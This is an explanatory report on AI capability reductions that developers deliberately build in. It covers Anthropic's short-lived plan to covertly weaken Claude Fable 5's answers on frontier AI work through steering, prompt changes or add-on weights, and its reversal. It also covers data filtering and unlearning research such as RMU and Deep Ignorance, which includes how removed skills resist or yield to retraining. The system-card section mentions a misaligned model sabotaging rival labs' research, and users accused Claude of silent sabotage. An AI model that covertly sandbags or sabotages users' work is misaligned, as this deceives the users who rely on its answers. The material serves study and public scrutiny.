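# Can users detect and understand capability reductions built into AI models?

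## What is a capability reduction built into a model?

A built-in capability reduction is a weakness in one chosen area of skill that an AI developer deliberately puts into a model before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described attempts to do this for cyberattack skills and AI research. Users who encounter such a reduction may not know it is there. For example, an engineer might ask a newly released model to speed up a kernel used in AI training, the small program that does the heavy arithmetic on the chip. The model returns code that works but is hardly faster than the old version. The old kernel may already have been close to the best the chip allows, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the developer may have made the model weaker at exactly this kind of work. In each case, the engineer sees the same mediocre answer, with no message explaining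 it.

Developers reduce a model's capabilities partly because attackers can use some skills, which is the reason Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives for limits on cybersecurity. Help with AI research can also speed up rival developers whose safeguards may be weaker, a concern Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for the same two models. These reductions matter to users because they rely on the model's answers and pay extra for a stronger model (Fable 5 cost twice as much as the model below it). They also matter because a researcher can mistake a weakened model's failure for a fact about the problem under study.

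### Weights, training and serving

A language model is a very large formula that takes a text, x, and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights, w, are the numbers inside the formula, often many billions of them. In symbols, the model computes p(next token | x; w). To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Whatever the model can do with chips or viruses depends on w, but no single number in w is labeled as belonging to either subject.

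Training fixes the weights. The training program shows the model a text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token (the loss, L), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Pretraining repeats this update over a very large body of text. Post-training continues it on narrower material, such as example conversations or programming exercises. In the exercises, a grader scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer eventually stops training and releases the model with the final values of w.

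Serving means running those finished weights on users' requests. Other software sits between the user and the weights. The developer may put standing instructions in front of the user's text, run a classifier (usually a smaller model that sorts requests by topic), or route some requests to a different model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights but differ in this outer layer. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards around it, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

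The engineer in the example has outside access, which means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. Weight access means being able to read, run and alter the model's weights. The developer has it, and so does anyone who downloads an "open-weight" model, whose weights the developer has published. Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic, for instance, has outside evaluators test several versions of a model, including versions from before the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Most users depend on the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. The system card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, as Fortune (2026) reported, and disclosed a limit on AI development work in a single paragraph.

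### Where a developer can lower performance

The earliest point at which developers can reduce a capability is when they choose the training data. They already filter pretraining data. Anthropic, for example, lists removing duplicates and sorting by classifier among its methods, though it doesn't present either as a way to remove a skill. A developer who wants a model to know less about a subject can use the same kind of classifier to remove documents on it.

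Developers can also limit a skill through their choice of training tasks. A model gets good at finding software flaws partly by practising, so leaving out the practice keeps it less skilled. In the system card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes whatever cyber skill it has mostly to general improvement. Whether an omission like this counts as a built-in reduction depends on why the developer made it. A company that skips cyber exercises out of caution has built in a reduction in the sense used here, while one that skips them because they bring in no revenue has not. The two companies could still end up with identical weights, in which case nobody could find out which reason applied by testing the model.

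A developer can also train against a skill, for example by having the grader give low scores to competent work in the chosen area. A related method, unlearning, is further training meant to remove knowledge or a skill the model already has. Neither method guarantees erasure, where the capability is no longer in the weights. The result may only be suppression, where the capability is still in the weights but does not show in ordinary outputs.

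All of these change w before release. Serving-time limits leave the released weights alone and act on something else while the model answers:

- A filter checks the request or the answer and blocks it.
- An altered prompt changes x, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- Steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the software replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets how hard to push.
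- A small set of add-on weights changes the formula itself for some requests.
- A fallback hands the request to a weaker model.

Add-on weights share features with both built-in reductions and serving-time limits. In the common "low-rank" version, the developer takes a large grid of weights W and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An add-on that small can sit in memory next to the main model, and the server can apply it to one request and skip it for the next, as it could with a filter. But the add-on also resembles a built-in reduction, because training produced it and it alters the weights. It makes sense to call it a serving-time limit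 if the server turns it on for certain requests, and a built-in reduction if the developer adds BA to W permanently before release, even though the arithmetic is the same.

Anthropic planned to use several of these methods on Fable 5. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the first version of the model's system card, which named prompt modification, steering and add-on weights as ways to make the model less effective at frontier AI development without any sign to the user. After two days of protest, the company replaced this plan with a visible fallback.

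### Telling the limits apart

Four tests separate the kinds of limit that a user might meet.

| | Does the user get a notice? | Can it change overnight? | Does it depend on the request? | Does it travel with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | Yes, if a filter issues it | Yes | Only if the model learned it in training |
| Visible fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden serving-time limit | No | Yes | Usually | No |
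| Built-in reduction | Not with the answer; perhaps in the system card | Only if the developer swaps the weights | No, the same weights answer everything | Yes |

The "yes" for visible fallback depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic's own apps show the user which model took over from Fable 5. In the programming interface that other companies build on, the default is a refusal with a stated reason. If a company opts into automatic fallback, the response data includes a record of it. An engineer using the model through another company's tool will therefore learn of the fallback only if that tool shows it.

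Notices also let users compare experiences. A user who sees one knows that a filter was triggered and can post the request for others to try. Interconnects' newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive, and reported that examples of requests that set them off were spreading online soon after the launch. Users have no such clear examples to collect when a limit is hidden or a reduction is built into the model.

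Hidden serving-time limits are worrying largely because they can change quickly. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could introduce or remove such a limit quickly and apply it to a very small share of users, even to one person, which makes it far easier to hide than a change in what the company trains the model to do. With a built-in reduction, everyone who uses the same weights gets the same reduced model, so two strangers can at least run the same test and compare results.

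The last column matters most when a copy of the model leaves the developer's servers. Anthropic conceded in the Fable 5 system card that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biology skills, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers that guard those skills are separate software, so a thief who had only the weights could run the model without any filter. A built-in reduction would still be present in the stolen weights, though the thief could try to train the skill back in. But a built-in reduction also applies to trusted users, whereas a developer can lift a filter for a hospital laboratory or a security team and keep it for everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

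Users can easily miss these differences. In July 2026, many users became convinced that Fable 5 had got dumber. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Users had mistaken a limit applied at serving time for a change in the model.

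One product can also have both. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said it had limited the model's progress in a few AI research skills during training, including kernel optimization for AI chips. It also said that it does not alter these skills while serving the model, but that a small set of topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, still triggers a visible fallback. The engineer's request would therefore go to the reduced weights without a notice if it involved an ordinary chip, but could go to an older model with a notice if it involved one of the unusual chips.

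### Existence, edges and size

Asking whether a developer made a model worse at something involves three questions that need different evidence: whether a reduction exists, what it does and doesn't cover, and how large it is.

A built-in capability reduction is deliberate by definition, so whether one exists depends partly on what the developer intended. A low score can't establish that intent, because models are bad at many things that nobody tried to weaken, but a clear, truthful statement from the developer can. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other skills. That statement alone shows that Anthropic attempted a reduction, but not that the attempt worked. The model's cyber skills might have been much the same without it.

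The edges are the boundary between the tasks that lose performance and the tasks that keep it. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic put kernel optimization and improvements to language-model architectures on the reduced side. It put agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps on its own), hardware development, and what it called traditional AI or machine learning research on the other side. The engineer's request could plausibly fall on either side. Speeding up training code may involve rewriting a kernel, which is on the reduced side, or reorganising the way a program loads its data, which looks like ordinary coding. Training may also produce different edges from the ones the developer intended. Spillover is an unintended loss in skills near the one the developer reduced, and no one can rule it out from a list of intended targets.

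The size of a capability reduction is the gap between the model as released and the model as it would have been without the reduction, so a model can match or even beat its predecessor and still have a large reduction. Measuring the gap requires either a version without the reduction, which usually nobody outside the company has, or the nearest available substitute. Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as performing "at about the level of Opus 5.5" in the reduced areas. Users can tell from this roughly what performance to expect, but they can't tell how large the reduction is without knowing how good Fable 5.2 would otherwise have become.

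Comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 does not help the engineer either. The few organisations that had Mythos 5 could use it as a comparison for the serving-time limits on Fable 5, because it had the same weights with some of the limits lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer pair as one underlying model too, but this time the reduction is in the weights, so Mythos 5.2 has it as well. If a better comparison exists, it is probably a snapshot that Anthropic saved partway through training, and the engineer cannot send a request to that.

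## Which models have shipped with reduced capabilities, and what were users told?

Almost everything the public knows about deliberately weakened models comes from the companies that weakened them. Any list of such models therefore leaves out reductions that developers didn't disclose, and it makes companies look worse for disclosing more. Most of the listed releases come from Anthropic, but that may only be because Anthropic writes more about its training than its rivals do.

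### Two early disclosures

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It reported in their model card that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Filtering suits an open-weight release, where OpenAI couldn't count on serving-time limits to block access to dangerous biology knowledge. Users were told the area and the method, but they can't tell from these how much capability the models lost. That depends on how many of the relevant documents the filter caught and how much a model can work out from the ones it missed.

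When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it said it had tried to reduce the model's cyberattack skills during training. It had begun Project Glasswing that same month, giving Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with advanced hacking skills, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that it had hoped to offer that level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were good enough. Opus 4.7 went to the general public straight away, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to want it weaker at hacking than at other things.

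The announcement gives no method or score. It doesn't separate the skills the company tried to reduce, such as writing working exploits, from those it wanted to keep, such as reviewing code for mistakes. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview doesn't show the size of the reduction either. The Fable 5 system card treats Opus 4.7 as less capable overall than the earlier Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview would probably have been better at hacking even if Anthropic hadn't changed Opus 4.7's cyber training.

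### The hidden limit on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the model's safeguards in two places, and the descriptions didn't match. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which a classifier would hand the user's request to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs."

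The post did not mention a fourth area, frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed that limit in the system card, where the software blogger Jonathon Ready noticed it. The programmer Simon Willison then quoted the paragraph at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). His post is now a useful record of the original wording, because Anthropic rewrote the paragraph a day later.

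In the original wording, Anthropic said it had already "implemented new interventions" for requests aimed at building frontier language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads one training run over many machines) and the design of machine learning chips. It contrasted these interventions with the visible ones. The new ones would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would answer less effectively itself instead of falling back to another model. Anthropic listed three methods (prompt modification, steering and add-on weights) but introduced them with "such as", so it did not commit itself to any one of them.

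All of this happened at serving time, so the reduction in Fable 5 was not built into the model. It is included here because the effect on users was nearly the same. They got a weaker answer from the model they had asked for, with no message. The case also shaped how people received later ones.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but customers could ignore those terms. Anthropic argued that it could avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" by enforcing the rule in software.

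The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Three parts in ten thousand sounds negligible, and for most customers it was. It may have looked different inside the organisations concerned. Suppose that all the affected traffic came from them. If t is the affected share of all traffic and s is those organisations' share of all traffic, then the limit touched a fraction t/s of their own use. For organisations of average size, s would be below 0.1%, so

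t/s > 0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

Companies that train large models presumably use these systems more than most customers do. If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, they would account for up to about 1% of all traffic, and the limit would have affected 3% or more of what they sent. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic published no breakdown and didn't define "traffic" in the paragraph (it could mean requests or tokens). But at a rate somewhere in that range, an affected team would have received a weakened answer in an ordinary working week.

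The estimate also covered only how often the limit would apply. Anthropic gave no figure in that paragraph for how much worse the answers would be, which would have mattered more to a team affected by the limit.

The hidden limit also cast doubt on a claim in Anthropic's launch post that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". An engineer building a pretraining pipeline would have been in one of those sessions, but Fable 5 would have given a worse answer than it could have, without notifying the engineer. Because affected requests were so rare, the claim might still have been true on average, but it would have been false for that engineer unless Mythos 5 had the same limit.

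Researchers began objecting within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to a leading model for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and thought they greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as cover for monopoly. Users also worried that they had spent money on tokens for a model that was not doing what they expected, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

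Other critics objected to the restriction itself, hidden or not. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else, which in his view both advanced the frontier and widened the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, joked about a model that would help with Alzheimer's disease until the work reached "the AI part of it". Making the limit visible would at least partly address Lambert's and Ball's objections, but not Howard's.

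Reactions were mixed. Goldman notes that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models and did not focus on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the release but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Some of the distrust predated Fable 5. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that made it perform worse.

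Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced "these kinds of silent interventions". That seems right for limits that target particular requests. But less than two months earlier, Anthropic had announced an attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, and a user of that model would also have received no message with a weakened answer. That attempt applied equally to all users and concerned hacking, which few people dispute is somewhat dangerous. With Fable 5, Anthropic was going to identify particular customers' work, some of it competing with its own, and quietly do it less well.

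### The reversal

Within two days, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a nearly identical statement to Wired, the company promised to make its safeguards for frontier AI development visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

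On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog. Section 1.5, on the new safeguards, now lists frontier AI development with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as topics that trigger a classifier and a fallback. The three examples are unchanged. Anthropic writes that the classifiers "narrowly target" such work and "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Its reason is the worry about speeding up less careful rivals, for which it cites a February 2026 risk report, and it says it remains uncertain how severe this risk is.

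The revised section no longer includes the three hidden methods or the 0.03% estimate. The changelog lists what Anthropic changed, which is more than many companies do when they edit a document, but readers have to find the section's original wording in posts like Willison's.

Among its smaller edits to the card, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the first version of the limit, meaning how far their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The footnote had been in the part of the card that assesses whether a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. It fits there because a model that sabotages a rival laboratory's research on its own initiative could look much the same to a customer as one that its developer has set to do that research badly. Anthropic kept a section on the first version's implications for the model's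 own welfare, and in its heading called the limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase is a little awkward for a company whose stated concern was the pace of AI development. On whether the restrictions are motivated by safety or competition, Breunig asks "Why not both?", and the heading is at least consistent with that.

The spokesperson warned that users of the visible version might see more false positives (harmless requests that the classifier catches by mistake) while Anthropic refined the system. In the card, the company admits that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

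Users can roughly estimate how much capability the fallback removes. When a request triggers it, an Opus model answers instead of Fable 5, and customers can test both. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune at the launch that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other leading models. She was describing general performance, so the gap on a specific task, such as writing distributed training code, could be larger or smaller. Nobody outside the company had even a rough estimate for the hidden version of the limit.

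The size of this limit can also change without any change to Fable 5. Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was Opus 4.8 in June. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and rated its AI research and development abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5. If the apps then switched to Opus 5, as the rule implies, users whose AI development requests were blocked would have lost little capability by that measure. However, the measure is how close a model comes to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, which is broad enough that two models can rate similarly but differ greatly on a particular kind of code.

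### Opus 5 and the missing cyber exercises

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of the system card that it had not trained the model specifically for cyber tasks. It had used similar wording in the card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, where it wrote that any cyber skill probably came from the model's general capabilities "rather than targeted training".

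Neither sentence includes a motive, so Opus 5 counts as having a built-in reduction only if Anthropic left out the exercises to limit the skill.

Some circumstantial evidence supports that assumption. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 5 card that the model was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and that its safeguards were "thus" similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. So the company decides how tightly to restrict a model partly by how well the model can hack. A developer with this policy has an incentive to leave cyber skills undeveloped, because it can then release the model with lighter filters and refuse fewer legitimate requests. The policy doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on this incentive when it trained Opus 5.

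The safeguards on Opus 5 were nearly as strict as those on Fable 5. Anthropic relaxed one rule and let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers use that kind of search more often. A security engineer using Opus 5 could therefore have a request blocked by the safeguards, or get a poor analysis of source code, which might be due to the missing training or to the difficulty of the problem.

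Anthropic did compare Opus 5 with other models on cyber tasks, placing it above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5. It said Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Buyers can learn roughly what to expect from this comparison, but they cannot use it to isolate the effect of the missing exercises, because the three models differ in many other ways.

Opus 5 had a warmer reception than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented it as a model for everyday use that was cheaper to run than Fable 5, better at many tasks, and an answer to some of the complaints about Fable. Customers who had been triggering Fable's classifiers probably would not have started by checking Opus 5's system card for whether its training had left out hacking practice.

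### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

By November, Anthropic had changed where it disclosed capability reductions. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it described the reduction on the launch page. Anthropic wrote, in a passage Breunig quotes at length, that it "took steps to limit advances" in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, and that the new models were at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas "including" kernels and architectures.

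Anthropic used the word "advances" to describe progress it had prevented, so no skill need have fallen below that of an earlier model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic rated that model's AI research and development abilities as "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Mythos 5.2. If both statements hold, a customer who moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 should have seen little or no decline in the reduced areas, and not much improvement either, while the model got better at other things. This inference is loose because, as with Opus 5, Anthropic's overall rating could hide a loss on kernels in particular.

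"Steps" could mean almost any training method that might lower a skill. The passage contains no benchmark scores for the reduced areas or for the ones Anthropic wanted to leave alone. The word "including" also marks kernels and architectures as examples, so the full list of reduced areas may be longer.

Anthropic said more about what it had left unchanged. It wrote that it had "ensured" the training changes did not affect coding, hardware or traditional AI research, which it said included interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model). Supporting that claim would require before-and-after measurements in each of those fields.

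Chip designers also can't tell from the list whether their work is still restricted. In June, Anthropic had named the design of machine learning chips as a restricted activity, but in November it named hardware development as unaffected. The training changes may have spared chip design, chip design may be among the topics that still trigger a fallback, or Anthropic may have meant other hardware (its engineers had used the new models to design working electronic devices before release).

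Anthropic then makes a promise that seems to respond to what happened in June: "We do not alter these capabilities as the model is being served to users". Read strictly, "these capabilities" are the ones named in the previous sentence (coding, hardware and traditional research), which Anthropic had said the reduction did not affect. On that reading, the promise does not cover hidden changes to kernel work. Anthropic probably meant it to cover the whole domain, because it next describes the visible fallbacks that remain there.

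Those fallbacks go to Opus 5, the model that Opus 5.5 replaced. An engineer who wants a kernel for one of the unusual chips gets Opus 5, while one working on an ordinary chip still gets skill at about the level of Opus 5.5. The limit that comes with a notice may therefore reduce the help an engineer gets more than the limit without one.

Anthropic was fairly open about the reduction made in training, which it disclosed on the launch page, but this did not restore trust. Later in November, some users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine learning projects. Breunig found those claims unsubstantiated, but thought that researchers at the leading edge of the field distrusted Anthropic largely because of the hidden limit it had applied in June when serving its model.

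### A neighbouring case at OpenAI

Developers also train models to withhold information, which usually isn't a capability reduction in the sense used here, though it can look like one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, lists model training among the company's defences against distillation, along with safeguards, detection and enforcement. One of OpenAI's measures of progress is resistance to "reasoning extraction", which means attempts to obtain the step-by-step working behind a model's answers. A model can learn to keep its working private and still solve problems as well as before. The training would reduce capability if OpenAI made the answers themselves worse so that a rival couldn't usefully train on them, but a training-based defence against copying doesn't have to do that.

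The table compares the disclosures. The entries under "size given" refer to skill lost, so the 0.03% estimate appears there only as a note.

| Release | Area | Method as stated | Comparison model named | Size given | Notice to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Hazardous biology | Filtering of pretraining data | None for the filtering | None | Model card |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Cyber | "Efforts" during training | None for the reduction | None | Statement at release |
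| Claude Fable 5, first version, 9 June 2026 | Frontier AI development | Serving-time: prompt modification, steering or add-on weights | None | None (about 0.03% of traffic affected) | System card only |
| Claude Fable 5, revised, 11 June 2026 | Frontier AI development | Serving-time: classifier and fallback | Latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8 | Gap between Fable 5 and the Opus model | Notice in apps; stated reason or fallback record in the programming interface |
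| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Cyber | No specific training; motive not stated | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | None for the omission; skill between the two models | System card |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Kernel optimization, language-model architecture and possibly more | "Steps" during training | Opus 5.5 | None; skill "at about the level" of Opus 5.5 | Launch page; notice with the answer only for fallback topics |

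## How does training lower a capability, and how completely?

Published methods for lowering a skill during training include leaving out practice in it, removing documents about it from the training text, training it out of a finished model, and concentrating it in a few weights and then deleting them. The methods differ widely in how much of the skill they leave in the weights and in what else they damage. Researchers can measure these differences because they train small models with and without the change, whereas users of a commercial product have no unchanged model to compare against. Most of the experiments concern biology or medicine, and none of those below tried to make a model worse at optimizing kernels.

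### Leaving out the practice

By the time post-training begins, a model has read a large share of the public web, including security manuals and much code. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that post-training only makes them usable. Their claim is probably too strong for long tasks such as building a working exploit, where a model also learns from the exercises. But it explains why leaving hacking exercises out of post-training removes so little, since the model keeps everything it learned from reading and lacks only practice in applying it.

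The skills that depend most on practice should then be affected most. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by more in exploiting flaws than in finding them, which is weak evidence for this. Related skills aren't directly damaged, because no training is aimed at reducing them. They only lack the improvement the exercises would have brought. For example, a model that practises exploits probably gets better at debugging too.

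Leaving out practice on a skill is also a weak limit. It can't hold the skill at a fixed level, since general improvement raises it anyway, as it did with Opus 5. Anyone with access to the weights who wanted to add the practice would also start with a model already trained on the textbooks.

### Filtering what the model reads

Filtering acts earlier, on the pretraining data. The developer uses a classifier to score each document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, deletes every document that scores above some threshold, and pretrains on the rest. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of unwanted documents removed) but usually lowers precision (the share of removed documents that were unwanted). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in one well-known experiment had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more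 than half of what it flagged was harmless.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, once with all the text and again with documents about dual-use biology removed. The first stage of the filter was a blocklist, which had about 6,000 terms according to EleutherAI's summary of the paper. Roughly nine documents in ten contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. For the stronger version of the filter, the team deleted the rest, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents. For the weaker version, they used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens and kept about half of them. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

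O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of facts that are close to hazardous knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

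The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, and the filtered models held out more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They note that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and they think getting good data would be the harder part for an attacker.

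The filtered models had lost knowledge of certain facts but could still use those facts if somebody supplied them. They did well on an "open-book" test, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, did impair open-book answers. So two models with the same low score on a closed-book test can differ in how much they benefit from a reference document. Search tools have a similar effect to the open book, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists them among the ways a model can acquire what its training left out.

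Anthropic's own experiment in the same year had more modest results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. A large model following written instructions did best on these, but running it over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used a much smaller model trained for the job. When they added the large model as a second check, the filtered model's score on hazardous questions went up slightly. They suspect that performance on the artificial documents was a poor predictor of performance on real ones.

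With the small classifier, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team reports this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model had learned very little of the material to begin with, so filtering had little to remove. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

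Data filtering that works for one model can fail for another. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, so OpenAI's disclosure of a filter does not prove that it reduced the capability. They add that outsiders can rarely work out why such results differ, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. For example, the training data of Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness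 and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Filters miss some useful facts partly because those facts appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. They therefore removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Among their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model was slightly worse at biology and no worse at subjects less related to medicine.

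A newer method combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text:

w ← w + cη∇L(w)

This is the usual update with its sign flipped, and c sets the size of the reversed step. With about a billion weights, the resulting model needed 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model made by filtering alone before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. That was still only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining. However, predicting medical papers is easier than answering medical questions, and the model still did worse on questions than the filtered one when the further training ended.

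### Unlearning

Filtering is only possible before or during pretraining, so a developer who wants to remove something from a trained model has to use unlearning. The crudest way is to apply the reversed update to the finished model, with no ordinary training in between. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried this on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Its WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But the method also wrecked the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any of the problems in a school mathematics test.

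Later methods add something to hold the rest of the model in place. The standard example, from 2024, is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to make this loss small:

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here x_forget is a piece of text about the unwanted subject and x_retain is a piece of ordinary text. h(x) is the list of activations that the model under training computes for x at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the corresponding list from a frozen copy of the original model. u is a random direction of length one, fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, and α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

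The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. If training fully succeeded, the later layers would receive the same input for every question about viruses and could do no better than guess. The second term penalises changes to how the model processes ordinary text. Neither term acts directly on the knowledge stored in the other layers.

The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, used a forerunner of RMU. It changed the weights of only three layers to push activations along the difference between those for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. RMU replaced that direction with a random one. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the earlier method lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while the MMLU score fell from 58.5% to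 57.0%.

Jin and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models from 2026. They then gave each model the same ordinary further training on general instructions, with the life-science material removed.

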